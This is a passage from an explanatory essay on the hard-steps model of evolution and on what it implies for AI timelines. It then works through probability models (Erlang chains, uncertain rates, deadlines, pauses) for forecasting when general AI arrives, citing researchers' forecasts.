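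The equal gaps are weaker support for the hard-steps model than they seem. If all five candidates were hard steps, the longest of the four gaps between them would be at most three times the shortest in only about 10% of successful histories. The gaps are therefore more regular than we would expect from the model, perhaps because researchers chose the candidates partly for their spacing. The match between the typical gap and the leftover time is more of a problem for Mills and colleagues, who do not explain why the Sun should end the habitable period about one typical gap after humans appeared. But the leftover time is very uncertain, and the hard-steps model does not predict a close match either. With five hard steps, the leftover time is within a factor of two of the average interval in only about half of successful histories.

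Hanson's other coincidence is the apparent emptiness of the universe. He estimates that civilisations which expand far enough to be seen from a great distance appear about once per million galaxies. If evolution usually produces intelligence on Earth-like planets, such civilisations must be rare for another reason. Earth-like planets might be extremely rare, or almost every civilisation might fail to expand. Mills and colleagues mention that Earth's starting conditions may have been unusual, but they expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. They also report that most people who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little. Limited searching explains why nobody has detected a signal, but not why no civilisation has visibly spread across the galaxies we can see. This apparent emptiness is therefore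 good evidence that something between lifeless planets and expanding civilisations is very improbable, but it doesn't show that the improbable part was a series of hard steps in evolution.

Mills and colleagues undermine Carter's original inference, because changing conditions could have delayed intelligence even if every step was easy. They have not shown that the steps were easy, and they say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen levels also don't explain some of the long waits. By their account, the air contained enough oxygen for eukaryotic cells by about 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest fossils of such cells are about 1.65 billion years old, and the oldest from groups that still exist are only about 1.05 billion years old. Fossils give only the latest possible dates, and nutrients or temperature may also have held eukaryotes back, but a hard step would explain the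 wait too. Hanson points out that a single hard step would be enough for Carter's reasoning to apply to whatever part of the window remained after the delays.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the new model but names the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, close to the pair of steps Carter suggested in 1983. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which concerns the absence of aliens on Earth, cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues as a reason to prefer models with fewer assumptions.

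Observations of other planets could provide better evidence, because the selection effect does not apply to planets where no observer had to evolve. If Mills and colleagues are right, telescopes should find that Earth-like planets commonly have atmospheres like those Earth had at different stages of its history, with oxygen on the older planets. If the origin of life was a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was the first hard step, many planets should have atmospheres like early Earth's, but few should have much oxygen.

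## Does evolution limit how many insights general AI needs?

Some researchers expect people to build general AI before long because evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human intelligence. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who made this argument from 1976 on, compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, so we can probably do it too.

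Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether this argument survives the observation selection effect, and used the hard-steps model to answer. (An earlier paper, *Evolution in the Multiverse*, had suggested that artificial life might also have to pass through a series of easy and hard steps.)

The most literal form of the argument is a plan to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have up to 10²⁵ neurons in total. On their assumptions, simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (They give 10³¹ as the lower figure, but their inputs imply 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual pace would have multiplied that by about 10¹⁵. Engineers could need far less computation,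 since much of natural selection acts on things like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether they would need 10⁵ or 10²⁵ times less. That leaves the looser form of the argument, that evolution's success shows the problem is not too difficult, whatever method engineers use.

Both forms assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but it might evolve on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find bats using it, whereas we would find intelligence on our own planet however hard it was to evolve.

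### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One person learns that their room is among the first ten and has to work out how the coin landed.

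Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as part of. Everyone in the heads world is in one of the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are. Someone who learns that they are in one of those ten rooms should therefore consider heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

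The self-indication assumption adds that people should take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. The tails world has a hundred times as many people, so before learning their room number, they should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the room number cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

| | Chance of heads before learning the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
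|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| With self-indication added | 1% | 50% |

The self-indication assumption makes the evolutionary argument look very strong. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as under the hard hypothesis, so our existence favours the easy hypothesis by the same factor. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, it would make no practical difference. Shulman and Bostrom add qualifications, for example that few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth if intelligence usually arose very early in a planet's life. Intelligence could therefore be somewhat rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

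It is uncomfortable to reach such a confident conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same rule makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we gave that any chance to begin with. In *How hard is artificial intelligence?*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft of the paper, one reader blamed this result on careless use of infinity, not on the rule. Shulman and Bostrom don't try to settle the matter.

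If we use only the self-sampling assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Carter reasoned the same way. Other facts can still be evidence, because the selection effect does not guarantee that we would observe them. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets that have observers. Finding sonar on Earth makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. Shulman and Bostrom look for similar evidence about intelligence in the dates of evolutionary events and in the abilities of other animals.

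### How many hard steps were recent?

Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which limits the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom follow Hanson's estimate and conclude that there were probably fewer than eight. If there had been a hundred, only about one in five billion of the planets where intelligent life evolved would have had a fifth of its habitable time left at that point.

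The bound on recent steps is more useful for AI. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that our ancestors very probably passed no more than one hard step after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. If the last hard step happened very recently, 4.6 billion years into the window, the model scatters the others at random over the time before it, so each has only about a 0.13% chance of falling in the last 6 million years. The table shows the chance that at least one other hard step falls in the same recent period as the last one.

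| Period | Length (million years) | Chance with four hard steps in total | Chance with seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the ancestor shared with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since the first primates | about 70 | 4% | 9% |
| Since the ancestor shared with crows | 300 | 18% | 33% |
| Since the ancestor shared with octopuses | 560 | 32% | 54% |

The bound is therefore strong for human evolution and fairly strong for primates, but weak for the history of brains as a whole, because the model easily allows two hard steps since the first simple nervous systems.

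The bound on human evolution doesn't depend much on the dispute over Carter's model. If Mills and colleagues are right that humans could not have evolved until the air held enough oxygen, about 400 million years ago, there may have been no hard steps after that. Even if there were two, the chance that both happened in the last 6 million years is under 2%.

Extinctions are a more serious complication. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that the model ignores disasters that undo completed steps. In the published paper, Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could make the model underestimate the number of hard steps, but argue that the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall later showed that frequent catastrophes can leave several hard steps close together in time. For two hard steps to fall within 6 million years this way, the first would have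 to be something that would usually be lost within a few million years. That is conceivable for small populations of early humans, so the bound isn't absolute.

Shulman used the bound to argue that general AI is more feasible than it might otherwise seem. In the LessWrong discussion, he pointed out that someone could reasonably have initially thought that human intelligence needed hundreds of separate, improbable innovations in brain design. The dates make nearly all such scenarios very unlikely, which leaves fewer lucky discoveries for engineers to reproduce.

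Many of the hard steps that remain are also irrelevant to building AI. Shulman notes that engineers don't need to reinvent multicellular life, because we already have computers. If the origin of life, complex cells and multicellular life account for most of the hard steps, only one or two are left for the design of brains.

### Many easy steps and one very hard one

A reader in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the dates also rule out a long series of easy steps, which would be evidence against easy routes to intelligence as well as hard ones. Shulman answered with the example of a billion steps that take a million years each. Each step is short compared with Earth's habitable period, but together they would take about 180,000 times as long as that period. The rare planets that completed them all would finish almost at the end of their habitable periods, so Earth's remaining time is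 evidence against this scenario too.

The answer is different if each step is likely to happen well within the window. A thousand steps averaging 4.6 million years each would take 4.6 billion years, give or take about 150 million. They would produce intelligence on nearly every planet like Earth, at about the time it appeared here. Carter would object that it is a coincidence for this total to be so close to the lifetime of the Sun, but such a coincidence is possible under the model. Engineers might then still need a thousand new ideas, even though evolution produced intelligence reliably. The dates therefore limit only the number of improbable innovations behind human intelligence, not the total number.

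They also put no limit on how hard a single step was, because the timing of a hard step barely depends on its difficulty. The last step towards human intelligence, for example, could have been almost impossibly hard.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong post, builds a pessimistic case on this possibility. It divides human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which evolution found by extraordinary luck. If a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired the hard module, selection could then have improved the easy one quickly, which would fit the dates. Engineers could not find the hard module by searching, so they would have to copy it from the human brain.

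The post's main argument for a hard module is a loose analogy with problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Commenters replied that complexity theory describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, so it is little help in judging how hard it is to reach one fixed level of ability. One also pointed out that chimpanzees show self-awareness and some understanding of other minds, so any such step probably came earlier. The scenario is consistent with the dates, but the post offers little evidence that it happened.

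Progress in AI has since made the scenario less plausible. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman recalled that in the 2000s he had thought of the brain as a backstop, because researchers could learn the right algorithms from neuroscience if they found it absurdly difficult to discover them on their own. They ended up making progress without relying much on neuroscience. He added that sceptics had repeatedly claimed that some fundamental limitation kept AI from doing certain things, and that many of these obstacles had disappeared as developers scaled up their systems. A hard module may still be missing, but it would have to account for less and less of what people can do.

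### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Animals outside our line of descent provide a different kind of evidence. The selection effect guarantees only that every innovation needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors. If something evolved independently in several groups of animals, it was probably not extremely hard to evolve, at least from where those groups started.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe its nervous system as extremely primitive, yet octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about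 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

*Children of time* (2023) adds more cases, counting at least eight groups in which social, tool-using intelligence appeared within roughly the last 100 million years, including parrots, whales and dolphins, and New World monkeys. It attributes this late cluster to the growing diversity of animals, since more lineages meant more chances for intelligence to evolve. If so, the chance of intelligence evolving rose over time, and a constant rate describes this part of evolution poorly.

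Unlike the dates alone, this evidence makes a hard step between the first nervous systems and crow-like intelligence unlikely. Shulman sees three remaining possibilities: human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals with crow-like intelligence, there may be a hard step between those animals and us, or the worm-like ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

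Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, which seems to favour a hard step, but Shulman and Bostrom give another explanation. Humans have driven many species extinct and now fill the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to become this intelligent usually prevents others from doing so, most civilisations will find no equally intelligent species on their planet, even if human-level intelligence is easy to evolve.

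In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman also explained why other animals might not have evolved human-level intelligence. Large brains and long childhoods have disadvantages. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand will survive a thirty-month childhood and benefit from what it learned. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which might otherwise go towards fighting disease or surviving a famine. Language and technology increased the benefits for our ancestors, because a child could learn far more from the people around it, and their brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

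On this account, the difference between chimpanzees and humans may be due more to scale and culture than to a new design. AI developers don't face the same limits, since their systems don't have to survive predators while they learn, and the cost of computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount used. The account can explain the difference without a hard step, but it doesn't rule one out. Human brains could have changed in design as well as in size, and we can't determine whether they did from the behaviour of crows and chimpanzees.

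Treating clever animals as near-misses has a similar problem, because a crow's brain may work in ways that could never be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are not easy to adapt to other tasks.

### Luck that leaves no trace

Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from their common ancestor. Nervous systems of this kind seem to have evolved only once, so convergence among that ancestor's descendants doesn't rule out that the ancestor was extraordinarily lucky. The luck might even lie in some obscure feature that had no visible effect at the time. For example, eyes evolved separately in many animals, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had.

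This possibility matters for AI if engineers have to reproduce the lucky feature. Shulman and Bostrom think it somewhat plausible that early neurons hide a difficult design problem, because computer models of them might lack something subtle but important. The artificial neurons in today's AI systems are far simpler than those models, and their success suggests engineers can leave out most of the biological detail. *Children of time* also argues that the ancestor humans share with octopuses probably had no brain, which makes it less likely that later animals inherited a special brain design from it.

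Evolution on Earth could also have been lucky in which kind of nervous system appeared first. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but only one kind in a million can ever support human-level intelligence. Suppose also that the first kind to appear spreads everywhere and leaves no room for better ones. Nearly all planets would then get a poor design and never produce human-level intelligence. On the few that got a good one, nervous systems would have appeared just as quickly, so we could not detect the luck from the dates. In Hanson's terms, this is a try-once step, which the timing argument cannot detect.

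If nervous systems of any kind were improbable, this problem would not affect the model's conclusions about timing, because the evolution of the first one would appear in the record like any other hard step.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could get stuck in a similar way, although people are better than evolution at switching approaches. An AI industry that had built its chips, software and expertise around one design might neglect a better one for years. But the better design would still be available, whereas an animal species that loses its place to a competitor usually doesn't get another chance.

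### Hard for evolution and hard for engineers

Even if we knew exactly how hard intelligence was to evolve, we would not know how hard it is to build. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution works through small random changes, each of which has to help an animal survive or reproduce, whereas engineers can plan, use theory and accept a design that works badly for years before it works well. Shulman therefore treats the difficulty of evolving intelligence as an upper bound on the difficulty of building it, and expects engineers to do considerably better.

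The bound depends on engineers having this advantage. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the evolutionary argument cannot establish that they do, and that support would have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. They also note that someone confident enough in the ingenuity of AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

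Evolution also had advantages. It could test every animal in the real physical world without extra resources, and it had vast populations and very long periods. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, but there were fewer than ten million humans at any one time before farming, so at most a few trillion individuals can have lived in our lineage in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If evolution found the changes that made us human without extraordinary luck, it did so with a much smaller search than the one that produced insects.

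A step that is easy for evolution can still be very slow by human standards. Earth's window is more than 5 billion years long, so a step that takes 10 million years on average counts as easy. An engineer might find the same innovation in an afternoon or might need decades, and we can't tell which from the fossil record or the abilities of crows.

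## How long would a chain of missing insights take?

We can't infer from evolution how long engineers need to find an insight, so a forecast for general AI has to assume a rate. It doesn't have to assume a deadline, because if nobody finds a missing insight in ten years, people can keep looking in the eleventh. With no deadline to exclude slow searches, a step that is ten times harder takes ten times as long on average.

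Suppose that general AI needs k more insights, that work on each can begin only when the previous one is in hand, and that each has the same constant rate r. The total wait then follows the Erlang distribution, which A. K. Erlang developed to study telephone traffic. Its probability density at time t is

r^k × t^(k−1) × e^(−rt) / (k−1)!

This is the chance that exactly k − 1 insights have arrived by time t, multiplied by the rate at which the last one then arrives. The chance that the chain is still unfinished at time t is the chance that fewer than k insights have arrived:

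e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

If k insights must come one after another, each at rate r, the mean wait is k/r and the standard deviation is √k/r, or 1/√k of the mean. That is 100% of the mean for one insight, 45% for five and 10% for a hundred, so a long run of small ideas behaves like a nearly fixed delay.

The tables below apply formulas like these to assumed rates. They are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

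### One insight or five

Each row of this table has the same mean wait of 100 years, divided equally among the insights.

| Missing insights | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 6% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 11% | 56% | 97% |

If two people both expect general AI to take a century on average, but one thinks a single insight is missing and the other thinks five are, their probabilities that it arrives within 20 years can differ by a factor of 50. The person who expects five can nearly ignore early arrival, while the other has to take it seriously. But the person who expects five should also be more confident that the wait will end within two centuries.

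The difference comes from the hazard, the chance per unit of time that the chain finishes, given that it has not finished yet. With one missing insight, the hazard stays at 1% per year. With five, general AI can arrive only once four of them are in place, so the hazard is r, the 5% yearly rate of a single step, multiplied by the chance that exactly one is left. It starts at zero and is 0.08% per year after 20 years. It passes 1% after about 59 years, reaches 2% after 100, and continues to rise towards 5%.

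A chain is therefore not memoryless, even though each step in it is. If general AI has not arrived after 100 years, the expected remaining wait is still 100 years with one insight, but only 40 with five, because some of the five have probably arrived by then. The 40-year figure assumes that nobody can tell which insights have arrived. Someone who knew that all five were still missing would still expect to wait 100 years.

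In practice we would probably know something in between. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and it then turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. An observer in 2017 could have noticed the advance without knowing that it mattered for general AI.

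### When one insight is much slower than the rest

Missing insights are unlikely to be equally difficult. If their rates differ, the mean wait is the sum of the expected times, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their squares. Squaring gives the longest wait far more weight than the others. Here are four chains that all take 100 years on average:

| Expected times | Spread relative to the mean | Within 20 years | More than 200 years |
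|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 20 years | 45% | 0.4% | 3% |
| One of 80 years, four of 5 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| One of 96 years, four of 1 | 96% | 15% | 13% |
| One of 100 years | 100% | 18% | 14% |

The chain in the third row has five insights, but its timing is almost the same as that of a single insight with a delay of four years. Dividing the square of the mean by the variance gives a rough count of the insights that matter for timing. This count is 5 for the first chain, 1.5 for the second and 1.1 for the third.

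A forecaster therefore can't rule out early arrival just by listing many missing insights. Several of them would also have to be about equally slow to find.

The order of the insights doesn't affect the total time, but it changes how progress looks along the way. If the 96-year insight came last, the other four would arrive within about four years, and the field would look nearly finished when it still had 96 years to go on average. If the slow insight came first, the field would look stuck for decades and then finish quickly. Rapid progress is therefore good evidence that the recent steps were easy, but weaker evidence that the next one will be.

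### How many breakthroughs do researchers think remain?

In a 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, offered a "wild guess" that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Smarter-than-human AI is a higher target than general AI, so the guess implies that general AI would need at most two. Anyone using the guess today also has to decide whether the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering, count as one of those breakthroughs.

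Yudkowsky's guess gives the size of the breakthroughs but not their rate, and a large breakthrough need not take long to find. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

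Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar number in January 2026, when he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026) before AGI, by which he means something close to general AI. The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. In an interview with Big Technology, he added more efficient context windows, so that a model would keep only the important parts of what it has read. He listed more gaps than breakthroughs, presumably because he expects one idea to fill several gaps, so we can't count the missing insights by counting the things AI can't do.

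Hassabis also gave dates, which imply a rate of breakthroughs. In January he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. By October he expected it in two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. If the median wait was then two and a half years, a single missing insight would have an expected time of about 3.6 years, while two would have to take about a year and a half each on average. The January forecast implies half the rate in either case, if "within the decade" meant by the end of 2030. Between January and October, Hassabis either came to expect faster breakthroughs or decided that fewer were missing.

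Other researchers avoid saying how many insights are missing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The other three-quarters might depend on one idea or on ten. Sutton thinks continual learning is a central part of what is missing. One of the main obstacles to it is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. He considers this an easy step in the model's terms, calling the problem "totally curable" with ideas he already has.

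John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (not the Shulman who wrote about evolution), thinks the number of insights still needed is hard to predict. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who call it AGI, and then starts to seem dumb after about a month. He said there may be more of these cycles to come than we expect. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that continual learning might remain unsolved while models failed to generalise beyond their training tasks, though he thought this unlikely.

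The sharpest disagreement is about whether faster research will supply the missing ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research soon, perhaps in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), another of Patel's discussions, he predicts that limitations such as learning inefficiently from data will then "melt away". On this view, the number of missing insights hardly matters, because they would all soon become easy to find. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert also expects AI to take over much of the engineering. He thinks two to three years is a reasonable estimate for automating research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But he doesn't think this will make the models very different in nature, and he expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution.

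### From a number to a date

Suppose that one of the required insights arrives every five years on average. The number of missing insights then gives these chances:

| Missing insights | Mean wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 10 years | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 15 years | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 25 years | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |

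"One or two more breakthroughs" is an imprecise forecast. At this rate, the chance of getting them within ten years is 86% if one is needed and 59% if two are, and over five years the chances differ by more than a factor of two. If none are needed, as Yudkowsky allowed, the date depends on how long it takes to scale up and engineer what already exists.

These figures assume that the insights have to come one after another, and that assumption can matter as much as the number of insights. Some of the gaps on Hassabis's list, such as memory and planning, look like problems that separate teams could work on at once. If three insights each have an expected time of five years and researchers can look for all of them from the start, the chance of having all three within ten years is 65% instead of 32%. The mean wait falls from 15 years to about nine.

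### When nobody knows the number

A forecaster who is unsure how many insights are missing can work out the chance of finishing by some date for each possible number, multiply each chance by the probability of that number, and add the results. Suppose that one, two and three missing insights are equally likely, and that an insight arrives every five years on average. The chances of finishing within ten years are then 86%, 59% and 32% respectively, which gives an overall chance of 59%.

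That is the same as if exactly two insights were missing, but very early and very late arrival are both more likely. General AI has a 13% chance of arriving within two years, compared with 6% for exactly two insights, and a 12% chance of taking more than 20 years, compared with 9%. Using the average number of insights instead of the full range therefore understates both chances.

If general AI has not arrived after ten years, the chance that three insights were missing at the start rises from 33% to 56%, and the chance that only one was missing falls to 11%. The chain was therefore probably long, which offsets part of the apparent progress along it.

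In one case these two effects cancel exactly. Suppose each new insight has a 50% chance of being the last one needed, however many have come before. Schulman's cycles might be like this, if each impressive new model had the same chance of not disappointing. With one insight every five years, the hazard is always 20% × 50% = 10% per year. The total wait then has the same distribution as the wait for a single insight expected to take ten years. If thirty years and six breakthroughs had passed without general AI, it would still be ten years away on average.

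Averaging can also explain forecasts that no single chain fits. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, as Patel reports, but his median date for full automation is 2040. A single insight with a median date of 2040 would have only about a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, and a chain of two equally hard insights with the same median would have about a 3% chance. This comparison is rough because Erdil's two dates are for different milestones. His early probability comes from the possibility that AI will speed up its own research on a fixed supply of computing hardware, though he thinks the evidence for this is not yet strong. His forecast therefore averages two cases, one where general AI needs little more than this feedback and one where it needs much more.

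### When nobody knows the rate

Uncertainty about the rate has a stronger effect, because the same mistake applies to every step. Suppose two insights are missing. In the first row below, each is known to take five years on average. In the second, they average either two years each or eight years each, with equal probability. The mean wait is ten years in both rows.

| Expected time per insight | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | More than 30 years | More than 50 years |
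|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 26% | 59% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 2 or 8 years | 42% | 66% | 5.6% | 0.7% |

Not knowing the rate makes a wait of more than 30 years about three times as likely, and one of more than 50 years about 14 times as likely. It also makes early arrival more likely, because both insights might come quickly.

Uncertainty about the average wait per insight remains however long the chain is. If 25 insights each take five years on average, the spread of the total time is 20% of its mean. If the average is equally likely to be two years or eight for all of them, the spread is 64%, and adding more insights can never bring it below 60%. Long and short waits still tend to cancel out, but an error in the shared rate shifts all 25 waits in the same direction. The trend-followers' argument that many small ideas add up to predictable progress therefore depends on knowing the rate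 as well as on having many ideas.

The shared rate also changes how we should update the forecast if general AI doesn't arrive. Suppose ten years pass without it, and nobody knows whether either of the two insights has arrived. If each insight is known to take five years on average, the expected remaining wait falls from ten years to 6.7. If the rate is unknown, the expected wait rises to 11 years, because the insights now have a 94% chance of being the slow kind.

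Long waits become much more likely if the forecaster can't rule out rates close to zero. Suppose the rate for a single insight is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per year. The chance of still waiting after t years is then 10 / (10 + t), which is 17% after 50 years. If the rate were known to be 0.1, the chance after 50 years would be 0.7%. The mean wait is infinite when the rate is uncertain in this way, so the median is a more useful summary.

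### If general AI arrives within ten years

Assuming that general AI arrives within the next ten years reintroduces a deadline, so the results for evolution apply if n hard steps remain. The last step then comes on average at year 10n/(n + 1). The chance of finishing n hard steps is proportional to the nth power of the time available, so if no step has been completed after five years, the chance of finishing by year ten is (1/2)^n of what it was at the start.

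For comparison, the table also gives the results if each insight has an expected time of five years. Such a step is neither hard nor easy when there are ten years to complete it.

| Remaining steps | Average arrival, hard steps | Average arrival, five-year steps | Chance left if no step by year 5, hard steps | Chance left if no step by year 5, five-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 5 | Year 3.4 | 1/2 | 73% |
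| 2 | Year 6.7 | Year 5.4 | 1/4 | 44% |
| 3 | Year 7.5 | Year 6.6 | 1/8 | 25% |

The last two columns give the remaining chance of finishing in time as a share of the starting chance. For example, the chance for three five-year steps starts at 32% and falls to 8%, a quarter of that, after five years without a completed step.

A sceptic at the end of 2026 might think that three hard insights are missing but still want to plan for general AI arriving by the end of 2036. In the cases where it does arrive by then, the first insight comes in mid-2029 on average, and general AI in mid-2034. If mid-2029 passes without a recognisable breakthrough, the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 has fallen by more than half.

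A breakthrough should change the sceptic's mind much more than a period without one does. If each of the three insights has an expected time of 100 years, the chance of finding them all within ten years is about 0.015%. If the first arrives after two and a half years, the chance rises to 0.27%, which is 17 times as high but still very small. The breakthrough should also make the sceptic doubt that the expected time was 100 years, which would raise the chance further.

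The average dates don't indicate whether general AI will arrive before the deadline. By definition, a hard step probably won't be completed by then, so someone who thinks general AI will probably arrive within ten years can't consistently think that hard steps remain for that period. They may still think that insights are missing, but they have to think those insights are fairly quick to find.

### What could close the window?

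The end of the ten years in this example is only a calendar date, so general AI could still arrive late, in year eleven.

The period of fast growth in computing power could be a real window, because researchers test ideas by running experiments and companies can't multiply their spending on hardware forever. Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that the four main drivers of progress would continue through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that so far they have. But if growth in computing slowed after 2028, researchers would still have the existing computers and would continue the search at a lower rate.

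The forecast depends on whether research slows down or stops. Suppose that three insights are missing and one arrives every five years on average. If the rate fell to a third after year five, the chance of general AI within ten years would drop from 32% to 15%, though general AI would still be certain to arrive eventually. If research instead stopped for good in year five, as with a real window, the chance would be 8%, leaving a 92% chance that general AI never arrives.

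An agreed pause would be closer to a window, depending on how long it lasted and what it covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that companies or governments might slow or pause frontier AI development, which would lengthen timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. A temporary pause that stopped all research would extend the wait by the length of the pause and otherwise leave the model unchanged. If the pause covered only large training runs, people could keep looking for insights in small experiments, and some of the missing steps might be complete by the time it ended.

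Only a permanent ban that covered every country and the research itself would close the window completely. Current proposals are far from that. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for developers to agree on limits based on how well a model predicts text. The article notes that this measure is not comparable between companies, and that competition makes any such agreement risky. Such a limit would also be easier to enforce against a large training run than against a researcher with a new idea.

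If a permanent ban could come at an unknown date, general AI will arrive only if every missing insight comes before the ban. Suppose that insights arrive every five years on average and that the ban has a constant 10% chance per year of starting. Each insight then has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the ban. The chance that general AI arrives is 67% with one missing insight, 44% with two and 30% with three. In the cases where it does arrive, each insight takes only 3.3 years on average, because the ban cuts off the slower searches.

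## How have forecasters modelled AI as a sequence of steps?

Nobody knows how fast missing insights arrive, so forecasters who treat AI as a series of steps have had to make their estimates indirectly. Tom Davidson used the track record of other ambitious technologies. The Median Group extrapolated from a list of past insights, and Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied their probability estimates for ten events.

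### One trial a year

In 2021, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built general AI yet. Davidson asked what this person should believe about general AI, and deliberately left out everything AI systems can do.

In the basic version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the estimate for the first year is 1/N, the estimate after n failed years is

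1/(N + n/s)

where s controls how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. Davidson mostly sets s to 1. Someone who starts at 1/300 then reaches 1/364 after the 64 failures from 1957 to 2020. To get the chance of success by 2036, we multiply the chances of failing in each of the next 16 years: 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of success.

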